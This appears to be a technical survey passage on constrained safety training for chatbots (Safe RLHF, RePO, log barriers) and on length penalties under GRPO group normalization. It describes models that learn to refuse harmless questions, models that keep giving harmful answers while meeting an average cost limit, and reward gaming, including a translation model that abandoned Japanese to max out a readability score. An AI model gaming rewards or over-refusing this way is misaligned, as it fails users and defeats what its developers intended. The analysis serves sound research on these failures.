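Imagine an opponent who picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the average cost is above d, the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the average cost is below d, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves only E[T]. A model that maximizes L against this opponent therefore has to respect the limit. The weight λ is now a Lagrange multiplier, and training alternates between improving the model at the current λ and updating λ itself:

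λ ← max(0, λ + α(E[C] − d))

The weight rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while the average cost is under it. The step size α sets how fast the weight moves.

Maximizing L gives each answer a reward of T − λC plus the constant λd. At any given moment, then, the model is training on a linear penalty, and the limit affects it only through λ. At λ = 0.5, a safe answer whose cost falls from −2 to −10 gains 4 points, the same as an unsafe answer whose cost falls from 8 to 0.

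Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work out where λ should settle when the objective also includes a KL penalty with weight β. For a fixed λ, the best model is the tilted distribution described earlier, with T − λC as the reward. As λ rises, the average cost changes at a rate of −Var(C)/β, where Var(C) is the variance in cost among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Raising λ therefore never raises the average cost. If the best model without any penalty already respects the limit, the constraint is slack and the right λ is zero. Otherwise the constraint binds, which means that λ is positive and the average cost equals d exactly. (This assumes that some model can get strictly below the limit.)

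### Two questions and one limit

A reward model trained only on helpfulness can easily give a high score to thorough instructions for something terrible. Suppose half of a chatbot's users ask which cleaning products not to mix, half ask how to poison a neighbor, and the limit on average cost is 0. The scores in this example are invented.

| Question | Answer | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning products | Full answer | 3 | −2 |
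| Cleaning products | Refusal | 0 | −10 |
| Poisoning | Full instructions | 10 | 8 |
| Poisoning | Refusal | 0 | −10 |

With no penalty, the model answers both questions in full. Its average cost is 3, so λ starts to rise. Refusing the cleaning question becomes better once 3 + 2λ < 10λ, or λ > 0.375. Refusing the poisoning question becomes better only once 10 − 8λ < 10λ, or λ > 0.56. The model therefore refuses the harmless question first. If it always refuses that question, its average cost is −1, which is under the limit, and λ falls again.

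If we ignore the KL penalty, λ settles at 0.375. The model then answers the cleaning question a quarter of the time and gives the poisoning instructions every time, for an average cost of 0. The algorithm has solved the problem the developers set, since no other mix of these answers is more helpful on average and still within the limit. The fault is in the problem itself, which lets a very low cost on one answer offset a high cost on another.

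Now suppose nine out of ten users ask the cleaning question. Answering everything in full gives an average cost of −1, so the constraint is slack and λ falls to zero. The bonus and the penalty are both part of λC, so both disappear, and the model has no incentive to refuse either the cleaning question or the poisoning question.

Training doesn't go straight to these resting points, because the update to λ adds up past violations. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.1, the limit is 0, and the average cost in successive rounds is 6, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. λ climbs to 1.2 by the time the cost reaches 0, and it is still 0.6 after the last round. The dissimilarity bonus is therefore largest just as the model becomes safe enough on average. The cost then drops below the limit, λ falls, harmful answers may come back, and the cycle can repeat. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM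 Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that these swings matter for chatbots because developers deploy the model from the end of training. It proposes modified updates to the model and λ that damp the swings.

### Signed costs in Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF, the method with which Dai and colleagues beat all seven of their fixed weights, applies this approach to chatbots. To give the cost a meaningful zero, crowdworkers labeled each answer as well as comparing pairs, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. For a pair in which answer a is more harmful than answer b, the cost model's training loss is

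−log σ(C_a − C_b) − log σ(s_a·C_a) − log σ(s_b·C_b)

where s is +1 for an answer labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term puts the two answers in order. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it, as though each had been compared with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is 0.

If the labels alone determined the cost, the cost would be the logit of the probability that an answer is unsafe. A cost of −2 would mean a 12% chance of being unsafe, and a cost of −10 a chance of about 0.005%. The linear penalty rewards a move from −2 to −10 as much as a move from 8 to 0, although the first would remove at most 12 percentage points of risk and the second would remove 50.

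Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a cost of at most 0 for every possible answer. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first of three rounds of training and to −3 in the other two. The lower limit builds in a margin. The share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5% over the three rounds. The team also collected new prompts and retrained the cost model between rounds, so the drop may not be due to the constraint alone.

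Their update changes the logarithm of λ:

log λ ← log λ + α·λ·(E[C] − d)

With this rule λ can shrink but never reaches zero, and it shrinks more slowly the smaller it gets. Suppose λ starts at 1, α is 0.01 as in the first round, and the average cost stays 5 below the limit. After 100 updates λ is still about 0.17, and it takes about 1,000 to reach 0.02, with safe answers receiving a bonus throughout.

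The first-round model did end up far below its limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) measured its average cost on 2,000 test prompts at −11.64, against a limit of 0, in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They also trained their own models without reinforcement learning, on preference pairs relabeled according to T − λC. With λ = 0.4, the average cost was −0.58, just below the limit, and the average helpfulness score was 4.26, compared with 0.39 for the Safe RLHF model. The starting models were different, so the training methods may not account for all of the gap in helpfulness.

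Liu, Zheng and Sun call λ = 0.4 the optimal choice for this limit, but being close to the limit is not obviously good. The costs of that model's answers averaged −0.58 with a standard deviation of 16.7, so if they were spread roughly evenly around the average, nearly half of the answers were unsafe. The Safe RLHF model's costs had a standard deviation of 10.1, and if they followed a bell curve, about one answer in eight was unsafe. Going well below the limit may have made that model less helpful, but it also made most of its answers safe, which the constraint alone did not require.

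### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. They warn that training on the average can leave some answers too restrictive and others unsafe, as happened with the two questions above.

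They tested this by training Alpaca-7B, the model Dai and colleagues had started from, on three sets of prompts chosen so that its average cost began above, near or below the limit. When it began below the limit, nearly half of the answers were still unsafe, and training with the average constraint didn't make the model any safer, as expected when a constraint is slack.

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, replaces the average cost with the average of max(0, C). Safe answers count as 0, so they can't offset anything, and the average is zero only if every answer is safe. The objective is

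maximize E[T] − λ·E[max(0, C)] − β·KL

This is a hinge penalty on each answer, with a threshold of 0. In the example with two questions, the full answer about cleaning products now scores 3 points higher than the refusal at any λ, and the poisoning instructions score lower than a refusal once λ is above 1.25.

The weight λ also follows a different rule. After each batch, the program adds α times the batch's average of max(0, C) to λ, up to a cap. Since that average can't be negative, λ never falls. In theory, a large λ doesn't penalize safe answers, because max(0, C) is zero for them.

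Implementing the hinge took some care. The training algorithm works with advantages, and a below-average cost doesn't mean an answer is safe, so cutting off negative cost advantages at zero would have been wrong. Peng and colleagues instead sort each batch by the sign of C:

- for safe answers, training uses only the helpfulness advantage, A_T
- for unsafe answers, it uses (A_T − λA_C) / (1 + λ), where A_C is the cost advantage

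At λ = 15, the cap used with Alpaca-7B, helpfulness counts for one-sixteenth of an unsafe answer's training signal. A safe answer gets no credit for its cost, whether −1 or −10.

The split differs slightly from a hinge penalty because the program still computes A_C from signed costs, by comparing an answer's cost with the cost it predicts for that prompt. If the prediction is 6 and the answer scores 3, the cost part of the formula makes this unsafe answer more likely. If the usual answers to a prompt score −10, an answer that scores 1 is 11 worse than expected, and the formula discourages it much more strongly than it would for an excess of 1. How far safe answers are from the threshold can therefore still affect training through the prediction.

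### Testing the rectified method

The main comparison uses test prompts from Dai and colleagues' dataset. The reward and cost models used in training also scored the answers, so Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge safety on another set of prompts as well. The SACPO method learns from preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Answers with C ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4o |
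|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
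| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

"Untrained" here means before safety training. With both starting models, RePO produced the highest share of safe answers, and helpfulness rose slightly.

RePO's average cost is lower than Safe RLHF's with both models, although removing the bonus should have let safe answers move back toward the threshold if the bonus had been pulling them away. Part of the difference comes from RePO having fewer unsafe answers. If unsafe answers cost 8 on average under either method, Alpaca-7B's safe answers averaged about −14.6 with Safe RLHF and −14.7 with RePO, which is practically the same. For Llama3.2-3B the figures would be −11.4 and −14.3, so its safe answers would be further from the threshold without the explicit bonus.

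There are three possible reasons. The cost model sorts answers into two clusters and may give nearly every harmless answer a cost of −14, which would leave few helpful answers just below zero. Because the model's answers vary, keeping a margin below zero also helps it avoid unsafe ones, as described earlier. And the formula for unsafe answers still rewards lower cost, which may affect how the model writes safe answers too. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

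More than the hinge differed in the comparison with Safe RLHF, which Peng and colleagues treat as a test of the hinge alone. For Alpaca-7B, the baseline was the model Dai's team had released, trained with that team's own settings. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained the baseline themselves, but with a learning rate less than half of RePO's. They also kept λ between 1 and 80 for both methods. In ordinary Safe RLHF, λ would have kept shrinking once the average cost was below the limit, but in this baseline it couldn't go below 1, so the dissimilarity bonus stayed in place even then.

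The results also don't show whether RePO reduces over-refusal. GPT-4o judged answers to prompts about physical dangers, hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious requests, along with 100 prompts from Dai and colleagues' dataset. None of these sets tests whether a model refuses harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. The gain in helpfulness suggests that the model wasn't simply refusing more, but confirming that would require counting refusals on harmless prompts.

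### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed and subtract λ·max(0, E[C] − d). This penalty resembles RePO's, but the hinge applies to the average cost instead of each answer's cost, so answers with costs of −10 and 5 still pass together. When the average is over the limit, the full linear penalty applies to every answer, including the bonus for safe ones. When it is under the limit, the cost has no effect on any answer. Pandit and colleagues say that their method enforces safety only on average, because they expect a constraint on every answer to make training brittle.

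The method does guarantee a bound on the average. If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and R_max, the best model under this penalty has an average that exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in helpfulness. With scores from 0 to 1 and λ = 10, the excess is at most 0.1. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ, which they choose by experiment.

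They also criticize how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A safe answer that loses to several even safer ones can then get a positive cost. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this reply as unsafe.

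To fix this, they trained a classifier on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe. In a test on 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, their classifier passed 786, of which people judged 714 safe, while the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94. In Peng and colleagues' test, by contrast, a Safe RLHF cost model passed 90.58% of a Safe RLHF model's answers, and the difference in prompts seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. People preferred the new method's answers to Safe RLHF's in 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. Because the classifier and the penalty changed at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed to this result.

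### Limits with a confidence margin

A different concern is that the average cost during training is only an estimate from samples. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore train under a stricter constraint:

mean(C) + K·std(C) ≤ d

K depends on the number of samples and on how confident the developers want to be. After training, the program tests the model on prompts it has set aside. If the test doesn't establish with the chosen confidence that the average cost is within the limit, the program returns no model.

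The standard deviation changes the shape of the bonus. Working through the paper's formula, and leaving out constants, each answer's reward becomes

T − λC − λK(C − m)² / 2s

where m and s are the current mean and standard deviation of the cost. The squared term counts against answers that are unusually safe as well as those that are unusually harmful. Suppose m = −5, s = 6, K = 0.5 and λ = 1. An answer that moves from −5 to −17 gains 6 points, where the linear penalty would have given it 12. Beyond −17 the reward falls again, so the bonus has a maximum. That maximum depends on how the model's other answers score, and not on what the developers consider safe enough.

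The stricter constraint also makes safety compensation harder. Costs of −10 and 5 have a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5, so with K = 0.5 the left-hand side is 1.25, which exceeds a limit of 0. But K shrinks as the number of samples grows, because the guarantee concerns the average and a larger sample estimates the average more precisely. With enough test prompts, a model whose costs are −10 and 5 equally often passes the final test with high confidence.

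In a single run at each of five limits, the high-confidence method met all of them, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 also preferred the high-confidence method's answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness on 100 test prompts. But the researchers trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels, so its zero point is arbitrary and a guarantee about the average score may not mean much.

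### Log barriers

Some methods try to keep the model within the limit throughout training, not just at the end. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that people may inspect or even deploy models from the middle of training. They start from a model that already satisfies the constraint and add a log barrier to the objective. In terms of cost, it is

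E[T] + η·log(d − E[C])

The logarithm falls without limit as the average cost approaches d, which pushes the model back. Differentiating shows that the barrier acts like a linear penalty with weight

λ = η / (d − E[C])

With η = 0.5, the weight is 5 when the average cost is 0.1 below the limit, 0.5 when it is 1 below, and 0.05 when it is 10 below. The weight never reaches zero, so a log barrier rewards extra distance below the limit even when the constraint is slack, whereas an ideal Lagrange multiplier would be zero. The barrier also applies the same weight to all answers, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones.

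Developers can weaken the bonus by choosing a smaller η, which lets the model settle closer to the limit. But the penalty then becomes steeper near the limit, as *CSPO* (2026) notes about a barrier method from 2020. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) proves that a log barrier can still lead to an approximately optimal model, but it is difficult to choose steps small enough not to jump across the limit.

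Chen and colleagues estimate the remaining margin from people's yes-or-no judgments and use the low end of the estimate. A smaller margin means a larger weight, so uncertainty increases the bonus. In their experiments, the barrier method never crossed the limit, while a method that adjusted a Lagrange multiplier crossed it repeatedly but came closer to the best possible reward.

### Constraints on how often a model breaks a rule

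*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost of 1 if an answer or action sequence breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The limit is then the share of violations the developers will tolerate, such as 1%. Costs of −10 and 5 would become 0 and 1, a violation rate of 50%, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. All acceptable answers also have the same cost, which removes the dissimilarity bonus at any λ.

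Girgis and colleagues mainly study how a changing λ interacts with the group normalization in GRPO. If the program computes T − λC before normalizing, a small difference in cost between equally helpful answers can become advantages of +1 and −1, as in the toxicity example, whether λ is 0.01 or 5. The lower-cost answer can therefore receive a full-sized bonus even when λ is close to zero. Their method normalizes helpfulness and cost separately before applying the weights, so at λ = 0.01 the cost would contribute only ±0.01.

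They compared the two orders in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with a limit of 1% on each violation. Normalizing separately made training more stable. The method also stayed within its limits better in a driving simulation and a mathematics task, without losing performance. But a yes-or-no cost doesn't reward making a serious violation milder, and random errors by the judge can bring back some of the bonus.

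## Length penalties and scoring relative to a group

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning tends to make that reasoning longer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mention in *DRPO* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while an ordinary model needs about 10. Generating each token takes time and money, so developers often subtract a length penalty from the reward. They usually train with GRPO, whose group normalization can give even a tiny length penalty a strong effect on training.

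### Why developers penalize length

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *APR* that the first complete answer in a small model's working matched its final answer 95.8% of the time on one set of mathematics problems. Across six sets of problems, about 40% of the working came after that first answer, whether the final answer was right (39.8%) or wrong (42.5%). Most of these extra tokens only rechecked the answer.

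Chatbots can grow wordy for a different reason, which is that reward models often give longer answers higher scores. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on reward-model scores. Its average answer on one test grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

The simplest remedy is a reward of R − λ·length, where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose λ is 0.1 per thousand tokens. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.6, a wrong answer of the same length gets −0.4, and a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets −0.05. The short wrong answer gets 0.35 more than the long one only because it is shorter.

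This matters most on hard questions. If 8,000 tokens of working would solve a question 30% of the time, the average reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. A 200-token guess that is always wrong gets −0.02. Working on the question scores higher than guessing only if it raises the chance of success by more than 78 percentage points. An agent that loses points at every step has the same incentive to quit.

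Length differs from harm in that reducing it nearly always saves money. A developer may prefer a 300-token answer to an equally good one of 600 tokens, so the threshold τ may be close to zero. If λ matched the value the developer places on saving a token, giving up on a hopeless question would be the right decision. The penalty causes trouble when λ is far above that value, or when training changes the trade-off the developer chose between quality and length.

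Plain additive penalties are still in use. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) subtracts length as a fraction of the maximum on questions where shorter reasoning has proved more accurate, and adds the same term where longer reasoning does better. Because the term can't exceed 1, no wrong answer can score higher than a correct answer to the same question.

### Advantages that sum to zero

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so the advantages in a group add up to zero. Penalizing some answers therefore raises the advantages of the others, including wrong ones.

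Suppose a model samples four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Without a penalty, all four rewards and advantages are 0, so the group has no effect on training. Subtracting a penalty of λ·length changes the advantages to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training now makes the shortest wrong answer more likely, just as strongly at λ = 0.001 as at λ = 0.1.

The same thing happens when all the answers are correct. Chang and colleagues derive it for their own reward, which gives a correct answer 1 − βL. Here β is the penalty weight and L counts only the tokens of working after the first complete answer. If every answer in the group is correct, the mean reward is 1 − βμ and the standard deviation is βσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of L. The advantage of answer i is then

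Aᵢ = −β(Lᵢ − μ) / (βσ + ε) ≈ −(Lᵢ − μ) / σ

The very small constant ε prevents division by zero. As long as βσ is much larger than ε, β cancels, so halving the penalty weight changes almost nothing in such a group.

The size of the length differences also cancels out, as it did with toxicity scores. Four correct answers with 100, 101, 102 and 103 tokens of rechecking get the advantages 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as they would with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens.

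To avoid this, Chang and colleagues train with DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all the answers are correct or all are wrong. The weight still matters under ordinary GRPO, because many groups contain both correct and wrong answers. In their test with GRPO, the model gained 4 percentage points more accuracy at β = 0.0002 than at β = 0.0005, and shortened its answers slightly less.

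Discarding all-correct groups removes the questions on which a model can most safely be brief. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) instead applies its length reward only to questions the model usually gets right. It compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers, and sets upper and lower bounds on the reward. The models' answers became much shorter with little loss of accuracy, although the researchers selected versions of each model that had lost no more than one point on a validation set.

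### A correct answer with a negative advantage

Li, Chen and colleagues show that a length penalty can make training discourage a correct answer. In their example, a model gives three correct and three wrong answers. The penalty applies only to the correct ones and lowers their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
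|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.73 | +1.58 |
| Correct | 2,500 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.60 | +1.15 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Wrong (three answers) | 2,800 to 3,800 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.85 |

The penalized rewards average 0.255, so the third answer is 0.055 below the mean. The table divides by the population standard deviation, 0.301, which is calculated by dividing the sum of squared distances from the mean by six, the number of answers, and taking the square root. Dividing the sum by five instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.329, and an advantage of −0.17. The paper gives an advantage of −0.17 for the penalized answer but 1 for the unpenalized one, which is correct only with the population version (the sample version gives 0.91). The advantage has the same sign with either version.

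The example uses an unusually strong penalty. Its rewards match a formula by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette with a weight of 1, but the highest weight Li, Chen and colleagues report trying with this formula is 0.4. At that weight, the third answer's advantage would be +0.69. The advantage would turn negative only at weights above about 0.9.

Easy questions differ because a group with more correct answers has a higher mean reward. In the paper's second example, eight of ten answers are correct, and at a weight of 0.4 the longest correct one, at 6,400 tokens, already has a slightly negative advantage.

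Other formulas do worse on those ten answers. ShorterBetter, for example, penalizes every answer by how far its length is from that of the shortest correct one. With the paper's settings, two wrong answers of 1,200 and 1,300 tokens score 0 and −0.1, while correct answers of 3,600 and 6,400 tokens score −0.4 and −3.2, so training would discourage both correct answers more than either wrong one.

A negative advantage isn't always a mistake. If a model can solve a question in 2,000 tokens, the developers want the 4,000-token solution to become less likely. But this can also discourage habits in the long solution, such as checking intermediate steps, that the model needs on harder questions.

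The DRPO method removes the possibility altogether by comparing correct answers only with each other. Each correct answer gets the weight

w = exp(b/λ) / mean(exp(b/λ)), with b = 1 − length/maximum length

where the mean is over the correct answers. This is the same exponential tilt that describes the best model under a KL penalty, and a smaller λ favors short answers more. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, the three correct answers in the table get weights of 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. The weights are always positive, so training reinforces the long solution less but never pushes against it. Wrong answers count against the model whatever their length.

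On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems, DRPO shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 77%, from 1,563 tokens to 356, and reduced accuracy by 1.1%, compared with the same training method without a length reward. Across four tests, DRPO shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 51% and reduced accuracy by 2.6%, while Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened answers by 38% and reduced accuracy by 7.1%. Accuracy fell more on harder problems. DRPO also builds on a different training algorithm from the methods it outperformed, so the separate treatment of correct answers may not explain the whole difference.

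### A baseline that wrong answers pull down

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe a related problem, which they call dilution of the length baseline. Suppose n of G answers are correct, a correct answer of length L earns 1 − γL, and a wrong answer earns 0. Write L̄ for the average length of the correct answers. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer is

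A = (1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)·L̄)

The formula compares L with a fraction of L̄, because the wrong answers add no length to the mean. A fair comparison would use L̄ itself. If two of eight answers are correct, both are 4,000 tokens long, and γ is 0.1 per thousand tokens, the baseline is 1,000 tokens. Each correct answer then loses 0.3 for exceeding the baseline by 3,000 tokens, even though the two are equally long.

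The harm is smaller than the formula suggests. Both answers still have an advantage of 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.3 loss. For example, rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and six zeros give the same normalized advantages as 1, 1 and six zeros. Dilution should matter more in algorithms that skip the division.

In the paper's experiments, the model lost the most accuracy on the easiest problems. Adding a plain linear penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer on GSM8K from 1,921 tokens to 421 and its accuracy from 85.1% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy fell only from 25.0% to 23.3%. The better explanation for this pattern is that the penalty weight cancels out in groups where every answer is correct, since easy questions produce most of those groups. Dilution doesn't explain the pattern well because it is worst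 when few answers are correct.

The proposed method calculates a separate length advantage among the correct answers and multiplies it by n/G, so the pressure to be brief is weak on hard questions and strong on easy ones. It kept GSM8K accuracy at 85.0% with 1,211 tokens, nearly three times as many as under the plain penalty, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from shortening the answers less.

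### Penalty shapes

Researchers have tried many ways to turn length into reward. The formulas below follow a comparison by Li, Lou and colleagues, and ℓ is the length of an answer.

- DAPO subtracts nothing up to a certain length. Beyond it, the penalty rises in a straight line until the answer reaches the maximum length, and is 1 from there on.
- Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives correct answers a bonus of 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min), which runs from 0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers get the same amount, but never more than 0.
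- Arora and Zanette subtract λ·σ(z) from correct answers only, where z is the answer's length in standard deviations above the mean and σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability.
- Truncation gives no reward to an answer over the limit, even if it is correct.
- GR3, the method proposed by Li, Lou and colleagues, multiplies the task reward by 1/(1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄), where ℓ̄ is the group's average length.

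To compare them, suppose a group has two correct answers of 2,000 and 5,000 tokens and two wrong ones of 1,000 and 4,000. The table gives the final rewards when the penalty weight is 1 for DAPO, Kimi k1.5, and Arora and Zanette, and α is 0.33.

| Penalty | Correct, 2,000 | Correct, 5,000 | Wrong, 1,000 | Wrong, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.1 per thousand tokens | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
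| DAPO, free to 4,000, full at 6,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncation at 4,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GR3 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

DAPO's penalty is zero for answers under 4,000 tokens, then rises with length up to a cap. Answers under 4,000 tokens therefore get no dissimilarity bonus, whether they are right or wrong. Arora and Zanette's penalty and GR3 have no such flat range, so shortening a correct answer always increases its reward. But both gate on correctness, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. Truncation has both a flat range and a gate.

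Kimi's cap stops short wrong answers from earning a positive reward, but they still score higher than long wrong ones. In a group of four wrong answers with 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the rewards are 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. Group normalization turns these into advantages of 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63, so training reinforces the two shortest wrong answers. The cap works like a hinge penalty whose threshold is halfway between the shortest and longest answers in the group, and that threshold can keep falling as the model's answers get shorter. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that shortening wrong answers in this way may encourage reward hacking. The reward in *ERR+* (2026) has a similar cap and still penalizes wrong answers that are longer than average.

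One reason to shorten wrong answers too is that they are often the longest, and it isn't known in advance which answers will be wrong. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *DLER* that a 7-billion-parameter model's working on competition problems averaged 245 steps in correct answers and 736 in wrong ones.

Even so, rewarding short wrong answers doesn't seem a good way to save tokens. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared giving a length reward only to correct answers with giving it to all answers. Limiting it to correct answers produced higher accuracy and shorter outputs. According to the paper, when all answers qualify, short wrong answers and long correct ones receive similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers.

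### Multiplying by a length factor

Li, Lou and colleagues call the problem with additive penalties a "compensatory effect", because a model can make up for a worse answer with a shorter one. Two propositions in their paper show how the effect gets into the advantage. Write B for a brevity score that is higher for shorter answers, and μ_R and μ_B for the group's average task reward and brevity score. If the reward is R + λB, its distance from the group's mean is

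(R − μ_R) + λ(B − μ_B)

If the reward is R·B, the distance is

R(B − μ_B) + μ_B(R − μ_R) − Cov(R, B)

where Cov is the covariance, which is the same for every answer in the group. GRPO then divides either expression by the standard deviation. In the additive version, an answer's brevity counts with weight λ however bad the answer is. In the multiplicative version, it counts with weight R, much as safety counts in proportion to helpfulness in OpenAI's reward h · s.

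When R is only ever 0 or 1, multiplying gives the same result as a penalty on correct answers only. But multiplying also works with the continuous scores of a reward model, where "correct" has no clear meaning. When Li, Lou and colleagues replaced the product with a penalty that applied only above a reward threshold, every threshold they tried led to worse chat performance than training with no length control.

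The penalty weight can still cancel when the penalty is applied by multiplication. If every answer in a group is correct, R·B equals B, and normalization makes the result nearly independent of α when α is small. The paper proves that some correct answers in such a group must have negative advantages. Its method discards these groups, as DAPO does, and chooses α so that a top-scoring answer of average length almost never falls below the group's mean. At α = 1, the model's answers became much shorter but its accuracy improved less, so α still needs tuning.

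In the paper's comparison, additive penalties reduced the task reward at every λ tried, while the multiplicative version kept improving. A run with Kimi's penalty collapsed during training. The researchers attribute the collapse to the additive form without gating, but they don't report the run's results.

They also compared several penalties on a smaller model. AIME 2024 is a set of hard competition problems and MATH500 is easier.

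| Training | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4,000 | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8,000 | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

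Arora and Zanette's penalty left the score on hard problems at about 41 but lowered the score on easier ones from 87.2 to 60.5. Wrong answers earned nothing under this penalty, but that alone didn't protect accuracy. Li, Lou and colleagues explain that the formula divides length by its standard deviation. On easy questions the model's answers all have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. In one of their examples, the trained model had to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees. It wrote one incorrect line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

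The two rows for this penalty also fit the derivation in *APR*. The weight in one is 20 times the weight in the other, but the length of the answers on MATH500 differs by only 84 tokens. Accuracy also differs, so the weight still had some effect. Li, Lou and colleagues ran all their experiments with GRPO. According to *DRPO*, Arora and Zanette's method compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it may do better in its original form.

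### Scaling each reward separately

The cancellation in all-correct groups is an extreme case of a more general effect. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are summed before normalization, the ones that vary most have the most influence on the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98.

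A correctness reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 1,500 tokens and the penalty is 0.001 per token, the penalty has a standard deviation of 1.5 and largely determines the advantage. When every answer in the group is correct, the correctness reward doesn't vary, so the penalty alone determines the advantage.

In their clearest example, they trained a small model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered one request with a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

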